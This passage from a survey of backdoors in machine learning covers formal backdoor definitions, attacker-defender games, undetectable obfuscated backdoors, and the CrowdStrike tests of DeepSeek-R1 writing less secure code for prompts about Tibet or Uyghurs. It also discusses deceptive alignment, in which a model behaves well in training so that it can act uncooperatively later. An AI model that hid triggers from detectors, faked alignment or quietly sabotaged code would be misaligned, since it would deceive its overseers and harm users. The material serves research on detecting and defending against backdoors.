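Whether an attack can succeed depends on how freely H can label other inputs while still fitting the ordinary data. Manoj and Blum measure this by the *memorization capacity*, the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that H can label, one label per set, in all 2^k combinations while agreeing with h* on ordinary data with probability 1. Ordinary inputs must have zero probability of falling in any of these sets, because H must be able to give each set either label, and one of the two labels disagrees with h* on any given input.

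Suppose each input has two coordinates, the second is always 0 in ordinary data, and the correct label is the sign of the first. A linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Clean data don't constrain w₂, so the attacker can use it. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate, and training on the poisoned data produces the weights (1, 10). The clean input (−3, 0) scores −3 and gets the correct negative label, but the triggered input (−3, 1) scores 7 and gets the positive one. In general, if the data occupy only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s.

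The capacity can also be zero. This happens when the data fill a convex region without gaps, because any tilt of the dividing line that changes labels in the region changes the labels of inputs that occur in the data.

If the capacity is zero, no attack can work. A successful attack would require H to contain a classifier that agrees with h* on ordinary data and outputs t on triggered inputs. But h* is also in H and labels those triggered inputs correctly, so classifiers in H could label them either way while agreeing on ordinary data, and the capacity would be at least one. Manoj and Blum also prove the converse. If the capacity is at least one for sets that the allowed triggers can reach, an attack exists, and a capacity of k lets the attacker plant k triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the training set can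 be very small, as it was in the face recognition attack by Chen and colleagues.

Memorization capacity describes a learning problem, so it can't show whether a particular network has a backdoor. It is also hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows exactly which images have zero probability.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu, allows a small amount of disagreement on ordinary data. It also lets the attacker change the function in any way, not just through training data. The functions take n bits, output 0 or 1, and belong to an agreed class F. The definition is a game with four moves:

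1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F such that f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to tell which.

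The defender sees the suspect function's full description and can draw more inputs from D, but can label them only with that function. Guessing at random wins half the time. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In this game, the trigger is one complete input, rather than a sticker that the attacker can put on many inputs. There is no target mapping, because an output can only change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The clean function f doesn't have to be correct, so if f gets x* wrong, f* gets it right and still counts as backdoored.

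### Why the order of the moves matters

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rules with indicator functions. The indicator of an input a outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other input. Suppose that F contains only these functions and that all 2^n inputs are equally likely.

Under the rules above, the attacker first commits to the indicator of some input a. The random trigger x* almost certainly differs from a, so f(x*) = 0 and the backdoored function must output 1 on x*, which only the indicator of x* does. The defender can run the suspect function on x* and answer "backdoored" if the output is 1. With 20-bit inputs, the defender loses less than one game in a million this way.

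Now suppose the attacker may choose both functions after seeing x*. The attacker uses the indicator of x* as the clean function and the indicator of another random input b as the backdoored one. They differ at the trigger x*, as required, and at b, but nowhere else, so they disagree on about two inputs in a million. The defender receives either the indicator of x* with an unrelated random input, or the indicator of b with x*. In both cases, the defender has the indicator of one random input and a second random input, on which the indicator almost always outputs 0. After a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases are exactly the same, so no method can tell them apart better than random guessing.

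Here the attacker has removed a special case from the clean function instead of inserting one. The two conditions on f* don't distinguish removal from insertion, because they still hold if f and f* swap places. Only the order of the moves makes f the clean function. The attacker chose f before anyone knew x*, so the attacker can't have designed f to treat x* differently.

The trigger must also be random. Suppose the attacker commits to the indicator of a random input a but can then choose the trigger. If the attacker chooses a and uses the indicator of b as the backdoored function, the defender faces the same two indistinguishable cases as before.

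### When the defender can win

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on ε and on the *VC dimension* of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. (The VC dimension is also an upper limit on Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity.) For a class with a large VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable if ε is far below 1/d.

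The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on them, and uses it to predict the output for the given input. The defender repeats this with new batches and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, a batch has at most a 20% chance of including one where f and f* differ, and the predictor's error rate is at most d divided by the batch size. For d = 100 and ε = 0.000001, that means batches of 200,000 inputs and an error rate of at most 0.05%. The defender provably loses at most about 0.15% of games in this case. For ε = 0.01, a batch would have only 20 inputs, which is too few to learn from.

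If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs for which F contains every possible labeling, make them equally likely, label them at random and then flip the label of x*. The flip changes the label of only a fraction 1/d of the inputs, and a flipped random label is indistinguishable from any other random label.

The best known predictor for this method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. F is efficiently *PAC learnable* if an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in F to any desired accuracy from random labelled examples. The defender can use such an algorithm in the same voting method, so efficient PAC learnability implies efficient defence as long as ε is small enough.

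A class of functions can be defendable even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. One example is a class of 2^n functions with random outputs. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender wins automatically. The proof assumes that everyone has access to a shared random function, though Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the existence of one-way functions would be enough. In another version of their example, each function may have one exception written into its description. This gives the attacker a valid f*, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is that exception.

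Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. The defence works when all inputs are equally likely, and it only counts how many bits the suspect tree checks.

For example, suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and never check the same bit twice, and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. If f checks k bits of x* and f* checks k*, the two trees disagree on every input that matches x* on all those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs, so k + k* must be at least 40. But the chance that f checks 20 or more bits of a random input is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. So f* almost always checks more than 20 bits of x*, and the defender can flag any input for which the suspect tree checks 20 or more.

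Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. The defence doesn't extend easily to other functions. They describe two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, even though every step of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender who looks for unusual values inside the formula would therefore find none.

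### Circuits that no efficient defender can check

Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and releases an obfuscated version as f. After seeing x*, the attacker "punctures" the key, changing it so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on x*. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*.

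The proof compares both circuits with a third, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. The third circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from the circuit for f. It differs from the circuit for f* only in one stored bit, and without the original key, the correct bit looks as random as the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore can't tell f from f*. A defender with unlimited time could, because the two functions disagree on only one of 2^n inputs, far below the VC threshold.

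This attacker writes the function directly, which an attacker who can only poison data cannot do. Kaneko uses this difference to explain why the impossibility result doesn't carry over to poisoning, and tests the explanation on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger condition depended on a single secret position in the input. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together as the number of training examples grew. In another, the secret made learning the condition as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker's attempt to install the condition nor the defender's attempt to reconstruct it succeeded.

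### What the game leaves out

Most of the attacks in earlier sections use triggers that the attacker chose, such as a yellow square or a date. The game excludes these triggers because x* must be drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The game is therefore a poor model of an attacker who wants a trigger that is easy to use. Christiano and colleagues accept this restriction because defence would otherwise be impossible in general.

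The game also assumes a given clean function f. A natural backdoor is already in f, so it doesn't depart from f and doesn't count as a backdoor. In practice there may be no single f to compare with. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) replaces the single reference with a pool of models that an inspecting authority trains itself. This fails when a provider trains on private data, because the authority can't build the pool.

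### Flagging a model or flagging an input

The defender in the game has to judge one input when it arrives, which can be easier than judging a model in advance. With the signature backdoor, a defender who has the weights can't find a triggered input in advance, but can recognise one when it arrives by checking whether the verification circuit accepts its signature.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put both tasks into one statistical framework. Clean training examples, including their labels, come from a distribution P₀. An attacker replaces a share γ of them with examples from another distribution P_b, so poisoned training sets come from the mixture

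P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀.

A coin toss decides which kind of training set the model gets. To flag a model, the detector must infer the result of the toss from the trained weights and some extra clean examples. To flag an input, the detector also receives a test example and must decide whether the example came from P₀ or P_b.

Pichler and colleagues show that no detector can handle every possible attack, even if it has the whole training set, knows P₀ exactly, and the two distributions are almost completely different (a total variation distance of at least 1 − β). If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing against some pair of distributions. If there are N possible examples, the training set has to grow roughly with √(βN). For β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, a universal detector for images like those in CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training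 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem. If all examples are equally likely in P₀, and P_b uses only a small secret subset of them, each poisoned example looks ordinary, and the detector has no evidence of poisoning until examples start to repeat.

The definition doesn't require the poisoned examples to make the model misbehave, so this threat is weaker than it sounds. The impossibility result covers every pair of sufficiently different distributions, including pairs where the "attack" does no harm.

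Pichler and colleagues also describe an attack that does work. Their detector projects each example onto a line and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can flip an example's label and shift its position so that this distribution stays the same. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved but the test result was not significant (p = 0.24). They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data, much as Khaddaj and colleagues argued from their examples. They also prove that detection can succeed when the number of possible examples is small enough.

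They also criticise most studies for testing a detector only on backdoored models and not reporting how often it flags clean ones. In this framework, a detector that flags every model has an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing.

### Correct outputs without detection

A user may not care whether a model has a backdoor as long as its outputs are safe. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare making outputs safe without detecting a backdoor to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them. They define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that makes an adversarial choice among the functions that are accurate on average. This definition covers a tax authority's fraud model that always approves returns from people on a secret list, even though the returns need no added trigger.

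In their defence, the defender specifies a "canonical" distribution of clean, accurate models that doesn't depend on the suspect model. A *secure mitigator* may query the suspect model, but its output must have nearly the same distribution as a canonical model's output, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate by testing it on random labelled examples. The security guarantee assumes that the real data has a suitable structure.

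The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting numbers modulo 10 is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and we want 3 + 4. We pick a random number, say 6, and use the program to compute 3 + 6 = 9, then 4 − 6 = 8, and finally 9 + 8 = 7 (all modulo 10). Any of the three steps may be wrong, but the result is right more than half the time, so we can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the majority answer, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

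For models that predict a number, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar when the correct outputs are close to a linear function and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To estimate the correct output at x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model there, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. If x* is 1 and the model outputs 9 at 4 and 13 at 6, the estimate is 3, even if the attacker has made the model output 50 at 1. Other corrupted points can spoil some estimates, so the mitigator repeats the process and takes the median.

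The hard part is choosing the two points so that each is uniformly distributed on its own. If they are, an attacker can't corrupt many of the likely query points without making the model visibly inaccurate. By contrast, the noise-averaging defence from 2022 queries points close to x*, and an attacker who knows x* can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

The linear method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input coordinates n. Its main drawback is that it can amplify small errors in the model by a factor proportional to n. For some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, a different method produces an entire clean model. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that for data without structure, removing a backdoor through queries is no easier than training a new model. They describe their results as preliminary evidence,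 and nobody has shown that photographs or text have a structure these methods could use.

Their setup reverses several choices in the game by Christiano and colleagues:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution and the correct or clean function? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input in question? | Chance | The attacker |
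| What can the defender see? | The function's full description | Only outputs for chosen inputs |
| Can the defender use correctly labelled examples? | No | Yes, in some methods |
| What must the defender achieve? | Tell whether the input is the trigger | Give an output the attacker didn't influence |

A canonical output may still be wrong. If an honest model would misjudge an unusual tax return, the mitigator may misjudge it too, but the attacker can't choose which returns this happens to.

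Manoj and Blum proved that filtering enough poisoned examples out of a training set is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger. A resistant classifier gives triggered examples their correct labels, so the defender can use it to find the ones that the attacker mislabelled. Their conclusion that removing a backdoor requires finding the poisoned examples seems to conflict with the mitigator result. The two are compatible because Manoj and Blum's defender has a poisoned training set to clean, while the mitigator has only a finished model.

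### Deceptive alignment, where nobody plants the backdoor

Christiano and colleagues designed their game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Hilton, one of the game's four authors, explained the motivation in a 2024 talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*: current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the training distribution but don't give good worst-case guarantees.

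In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is a deceptive one. The trigger x* is an input that shows that the model is no longer in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as the adversary, since there is no attacker. Judging inputs one at a time makes sense here because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

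The VC threshold seems encouraging at first. A neural network's VC dimension d is similar to its number of parameters, and the Alignment Research Center assumes that training sets grow in proportion to that number. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and training would remove the behaviour. So ε is probably small enough that the defender can win the game.

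However, the winning method relies on the trigger being random. It trains new predictors on batches that probably contain no inputs where f and f* differ. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. Training a new model could also produce deception for the same reasons as the first time. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the process by which a model concludes that it has left training. However, they have few examples of such defences.

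The result on circuits is also only a partial guide to trained networks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated function with a punctured key, but trained networks are already hard to understand. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that standard safety training can obfuscate the model, as an adversary would. However, developers can observe the whole training process, and a defender with similar information about the circuits, namely the original key, could easily detect the trigger.

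The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes variants of the game that might fit deceptive alignment better. The clean function could come from training on a dataset, or the attacker could have limited computing power. The attacker could also choose the trigger, provided that the trigger has some property that takes a lot of computation to check. In another variant, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation, just as developers can observe training.

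## Verdicts of the definitions on disputed cases

No case in the table below counts as a backdoor under all five definitions. To give verdicts, each definition needs one fixed wording:

- *Trigger and target:* the model is right on clean inputs, and a change that keeps the correct answer makes the model give a chosen wrong answer at a high rate.
- *Planted feature:* someone altered part of the training data, and the alteration made the model vulnerable to the trigger without hurting its performance on clean inputs.
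- *Undetectable key:* a key lets its holder flip the output with a small change to the input, and no efficient test can distinguish models made this way from honestly trained ones.
- *Key with advantage:* the key holder can achieve an effect that nobody else can achieve efficiently, even with all the weights.
- *Clean function:* the model agrees with a given clean function on nearly all ordinary inputs and departs from it on a few special ones.

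Two of these wordings are looser than the originals. Bogdanov and colleagues defined the key's advantage only for collisions, but the table applies the same requirement to any effect. The table also omits Christiano and colleagues' rule that the trigger must be picked at random, because that rule would exclude every trigger an attacker chose. "Depends" means that the verdict changes with a choice the definition leaves open.

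| Case | Trigger and target | Planted feature | Undetectable key | Key with advantage | Clean function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch planted by poisoning | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Tennis ball | depends | no | yes | no | no |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | depends | no | yes | no | no |
| Owner's watermark trigger set | depends | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ability locked behind a licence key | depends | depends | depends | depends | depends |
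| Openly trained refusal rule | depends | depends | depends | no | depends |
| Misbehaviour from a certain year on | yes | yes | no | no | depends |
| Worse code on sensitive subjects | depends | depends | no | no | depends |
| Backdoor that appears after quantization | no | no | no | no | no |
| Planted collisions | no | no | no | yes | no |

### Planted and natural triggers

The planted patch fails both definitions that involve a key, because queries can expose it and anyone who has heard of it can use it. The year trigger fails them for the same reasons, since a tester can find it by trying a few dozen years. Its verdict of "depends" comes from the requirement that departures from the clean function be rare, because prompts dated 2024 stopped being rare once that year began.

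Nobody altered the data in the tennis ball case or planted the universal perturbation, so neither is a planted feature. Neither is a departure from a clean function, because the honestly trained model is itself the reference. (With the true labels as the reference, the perturbation would count.)

Both cases count as backdoors under the undetectable-key definition, because honest training can serve as the malicious procedure, with the ball or the perturbation as the key. Applying the definition only to robust training methods, as advised, would exclude both, but the definition doesn't include this restriction.

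Under the trigger-and-target definition, the verdict on the tennis ball depends on whether "tennis ball" is a wrong label for a photograph that now contains one. The perturbation counts as a backdoor trigger only if it makes the model assign one chosen label to most images.

### Watermarks and how an owner proves a claim

Adi and colleagues split the ownership check into three algorithms. The first draws the trigger images and their labels at random and makes a *commitment* to each. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can see what is inside, and the owner can't change it later. The owner publishes the commitments and keeps the images and labels secret. The second algorithm trains the trigger set into the model. In the third, a judge checks three things:

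1. Every label is wrong for its image. An image with no correct label passes.
2. The images and labels match the published commitments.
3. The model gives the committed labels, with only a small share of exceptions.

Without the commitments, anyone could run a stolen model on 100 abstract images, record its outputs and present the list as a watermark, which would pass the other two checks. The owner therefore has to publish the commitments before any dispute, and Adi and colleagues suggest using a time-stamped public record. If a cheat commits to random labels without knowing the model, the chance of passing with ten classes, 100 images and ten allowed mistakes is below 1 in 10⁷⁷.

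An attack and a watermark are the same formal object because the watermarking scheme marks a model by running the backdooring algorithm. Adi and colleagues prove that any strong backdoor, combined with commitments, gives a valid watermark. The owner wants the backdoor to persist, which is what the victim of an attack fears. Adi and colleagues tried to remove the watermark with four kinds of fine-tuning, giving the thief as much data and training time as the owner had. The watermark largely survived all four if the trigger images had been in the training data from the start. If the owner had added the images to a finished model, the watermark weakened severely on the hundred-class task when the thief reset the output layer and retrained the whole network.

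The check reveals the trigger set to the judge, and a dishonest judge could leak it to someone who would then train the watermark away. Adi and colleagues propose planting several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, or using a proof that reveals nothing about the set.

This watermark is a planted feature, whoever owns the model, because the owner added images to the training data and those images caused the behaviour. The trigger-and-target definition gives no clear verdict because an abstract image has no correct label for the model to get wrong. The watermark fails the undetectable-key definition because the trigger images are separate pictures, not small changes to a given input. The key gives no advantage in the table's sense either, since anyone with the model can find images that get odd labels, while the owner's advantage comes from having committed first.

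A watermark based on digital signatures gets nearly the opposite verdicts. Ngo and colleagues turn the signature-checking circuit from their attack into a watermark. A valid signature makes the model give the owner's labels for 100 chosen images. On CIFAR-10, the model gave all 100 labels with valid signatures and 14 without. Nobody changed the classifier's training data, so there is no planted feature. But a tester who can only query the model can't find the watermark, and nobody without the signing key can forge a signature.

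### Licence keys

A licence key in the prompt is a trigger that unlocks good behaviour. *Locket* (2025), on selling extra features of a language model, describes such a password as a trigger that serves as a credential. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) lists several beneficial backdoors: SudoLM opens a model's full knowledge to users with a key, password-locked models hide chosen abilities, and Identity Lock ignores requests without the right wake word. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) presents its lock as a defence against unauthorised use, after an introduction on the dangers of hidden triggers. Its training data pair authorised requests with useful answers and all others with a dummy response.

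Ngo and colleagues also use their circuit as a login, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.3% accurate with a valid key and 9.9% accurate, about chance, without one. Under the trigger-and-target definition, whether this is a backdoor depends on which inputs count as clean. If clean inputs have no key, the model fails the accuracy requirement. If they include the key, the model is accurate and the trigger is leaving the key out. The wrong labels then follow a rule based on the image and a secret key, so the verdict also depends on whether a target mapping may be that complicated.

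The planted-feature definition covers a lock that someone trains into the network through altered data, as long as clean inputs include the key. It doesn't cover a separate circuit.

The clean-function definition's verdict on a password-locked model depends on which of two reasonable references is used. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password is missing. The locked model has a backdoor if the reference is the weaker model, because the two differ only on the rare prompts that contain the password, but it has no backdoor if the reference is the unlocked model, because those two differ on almost every prompt where the hidden ability matters.

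The verdict under the undetectable-key definition also depends on what counts as honest training. If honest training would have produced the weaker model, someone who can only query the locked model may notice nothing. Someone with the weights has a good test, because *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* also reports that a small number of demonstrations can recover a locked ability, and a model that never had the ability probably wouldn't acquire it so quickly. If the published training method includes the lock, the honest and suspect procedures are the same, so there is nothing to detect.

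If training on a few demonstrations can unlock a model, the key holder has little advantage over someone with the weights. Ngo and colleagues claim security only against people limited to querying the model, because anyone with the weights could remove the circuit. A developer can instead withhold some of the parameters, but the advantage requirement was written for cases where outsiders have the whole model.

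### Refusal rules trained in the open

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot won't recommend medicine doses and trains it on a few thousand polite refusals. An attacker would use the same method, training the model on examples in which a certain subject leads to a certain reply. Anyone can trigger the refusal, so it gives nobody an advantage. The other four definitions don't settle whether the refusal is a backdoor.

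Whether the refusals are a planted feature depends on which training set was the clean one. If it was the set without the refusals, someone altered it and the alteration caused the behaviour. If the company's intended dataset always included them, nobody altered anything. The clean function could likewise be a chatbot with or without the rule. Under the undetectable-key definition, a single question about doses exposes the rule if honest training omits it. If honest training includes the rule, the honest and suspect procedures are identical. The trigger-and-target definition requires a wrong answer, and the company and a frustrated user may disagree about whether the refusal is wrong.

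Announcing the rule changes which reference is reasonable but doesn't change the weights or any output, so openness can affect these verdicts only through the choice of reference.

Auditors have to build a reference when there is no agreed one. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, with a baseline group of other models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 deviated more than the baseline models in all ten categories of question, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive US politics. Most of the baseline models were Western, and the paper notes that Eastern ones could give different results, so a refusal that counts as a departure from one baseline may be normal in another.

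### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model that complies but does worse work is a harder case. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 by the US security firm CrowdStrike. The firm ran the published weights directly to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own app. It wrote 50 coding tasks and began each prompt with a standard instruction to generate code, to which it added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 variants of the instruction and five repetitions, there were 30,250 prompts.

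Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without an added phrase, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly left severe flaws in a web application it built for a Uyghur group. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's panel without logging in. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

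DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line apology instead of the code. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the weights.

The evidence for the Tibet effect is weaker than the headline implies. Fifty tasks and five repetitions give 250 answers per variant, and a difference of 8.2 points between two groups of that size is about 2.2 standard errors. That would pass a single test at the usual 5% level, but about six of 120 variants would pass by chance. The baseline isn't very stable either. An earlier news report on CrowdStrike's research, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, put it at about 23%.

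CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. This would be an accidental side effect of deliberate training. Dubiński and colleagues provide some indirect support. They repeated their insecure-code experiment on a related model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which again seemed aligned until the prompt set it up as a coding assistant. Narrow training can therefore have hidden, conditional effects on a DeepSeek model, but in that experiment training on bad code led to bad answers, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that training unrelated to code led to bad code.

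*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes four experiments in a failed attempt to replicate the result. The experiment closest to the original used two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five repetitions, and found no noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no grading didn't change this, and the model solved general programming problems normally with the triggers present. A test on 282 samples from a public security benchmark, graded by conventional code analysis, also found no difference.

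This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. An effect of 8.2 points would reach significance only about 28% of the time with 100 answers per condition, and about 64% of the time with 282 samples, assuming the same baseline. But the baseline was very different. In one experiment, the grader judged 85% of the answers vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that share. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

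*What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, tested newer models with a related trigger. When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6. These numbers are less reliable than they look because, due to refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, fewer than one per combination of model, task and trigger phrase. The company writes that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, the researcher Lukasz Olejnik doubts the causal claims, while Lennart Heim finds the study credible but considers deliberate sleeper agents "pretty implausible".

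If the effect is real, the verdict under the trigger-and-target definition depends on how one measures success. A rate of 27.2% is far below the 50% or 90% that researchers usually require, but a definition based on the difference between two rates could accept 8.2 points. The effect would be a planted feature if CrowdStrike's explanation is right, because someone changed the training data and the change caused the flaws, even though nobody wanted them. It would not be one if the model picked up the association from ordinary web text. The case fails the undetectable-key definition because mentioning Tibet doesn't reliably flip the output, and because anyone can mention it, so a key holder would have no advantage. For the clean-function definition, the natural reference would be a version of DeepSeek-R1 without the political training, but nobody outside the company has that model.

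### Two cases that most definitions miss

The quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues is deliberate and harmful, yet it meets none of the five definitions. Its trigger is a change to the weights, but the trigger-and-target and undetectable-key definitions require a change to the input, and the planted-feature definition measures success on altered inputs. Any user can round the weights, so no one has an advantage. Before rounding, the model writes secure code and doesn't depart from a clean function in the relevant way. After rounding, it writes insecure code for nearly all ordinary requests, so the departure isn't rare. The backdoor lies in the relation between the functions before and after rounding, and each of the five definitions applies to only one function. The attack does meet the general form with a condition C on inputs, weights and random choices.

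Planted collisions count as backdoors only under the definition written for them. They have no target label, the trainer doesn't alter any data, and the key leaves the output nearly unchanged instead of flipping it. They also don't depart from a clean function, since honestly trained networks of this kind usually contain such collisions too.

### Provenance, secrecy and the reference

Provenance separates the planted patch from the tennis ball and the universal perturbation. All three let someone control a model's answer with a simple change to the image, but only the patch's effect comes from tampering. Secrecy separates the planted collisions from the patch and the year trigger, which anyone who knows about them can use. The verdicts on the licence key, the refusal rule and the coding case depend mainly on the reference. The coding case is harder because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how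 the behaviour arose.

No case on the list meets every definition, and this is probably not due to the choice of cases. If honest models are robust and testers can only query the model, the signature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues meets every definition except planted feature. It fails that one because the attacker doesn't alter the training data. Moving the attack into the data creates a different problem, since by Kaneko's result, a feature planted only through the labels of poisoned data can't give its holder a lasting secret advantage.

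### Why malice is missing

None of the five definitions requires malice. Their formal parts refer to functions, datasets, probability distributions and algorithms, not to motives. "Attacker" means whoever chooses the altered data or holds the key, and could be replaced with "owner" without changing any formula or proof. A security guarantee also has to hold against every efficient algorithm, whatever its user's motives, so a condition on motives would only weaken it. Even the planted-feature definition, which depends on what caused the vulnerability, does not depend on why anyone changed the data.

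Malice comes from the text surrounding the definitions. Adi and colleagues call backdooring undesirable in most cases and then describe their watermark as turning "this curse into a blessing". Ngo and colleagues subtitle their paper "Boon and Bane" and sort uses of the same circuit into good and bad backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues introduce an adversarial trainer and later suggest that one can "flip the threat model" and treat the same key as proof of ownership. In each case, whether the mathematics describes an attack depends on the threat model, the paper's description of who wants what.

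Outside the technical literature, readers can quickly take a finding about a model's behaviour as a finding about its developers' intent. A policy brief by FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, treats CrowdStrike's result as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", although CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. Deciding between these readings would require evidence of what DeepSeek's developers knew and wanted, such as training records or internal messages.

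## How the choice of definition shapes attack taxonomies

Surveys of backdoor attacks often start with a formal definition and then sort the attacks into types, most of which come from the variables in the definition. For example, a survey can sort attacks by trigger or by the attacker's label if its definition has a variable for that property. An attack that changes something the definition holds fixed doesn't fit naturally into the survey's types.

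Variables in a definition can also lead researchers to cases nobody has seen before. The definition by Tao and colleagues lets researchers choose the space in which they measure a trigger's size, such as pixels or style. To show how general the definition is, Tao and colleagues tried the image's frequency components and found a new natural backdoor whose pattern looks like raindrops or water waves.

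### Trigger types from three risks

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, build their taxonomy on three risks. For a classifier C, a trigger function τ and a target mapping η, these are:

- **Standard risk:** R_s = Pr[C(x) ≠ y], the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong.
- **Backdoor risk:** R_b = Pr[C(τ(x)) ≠ η(y)], the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails.
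- **Perceivable risk:** R_p = E[D(τ(x))], where D is 1 if a person or a program can recognise the triggered input as malicious, and 0 otherwise.

The standard and backdoor risks restate the two conditions of the trigger-and-target definition, and 1 − R_b is the attack success rate. The perceivable risk is an addition. The attacker chooses the model's weights w and a trigger pattern t from a set T so as to minimise

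R_s(clean examples) + λ₁ · R_b(poisoned examples) + λ₂ · R_p(poisoned examples).

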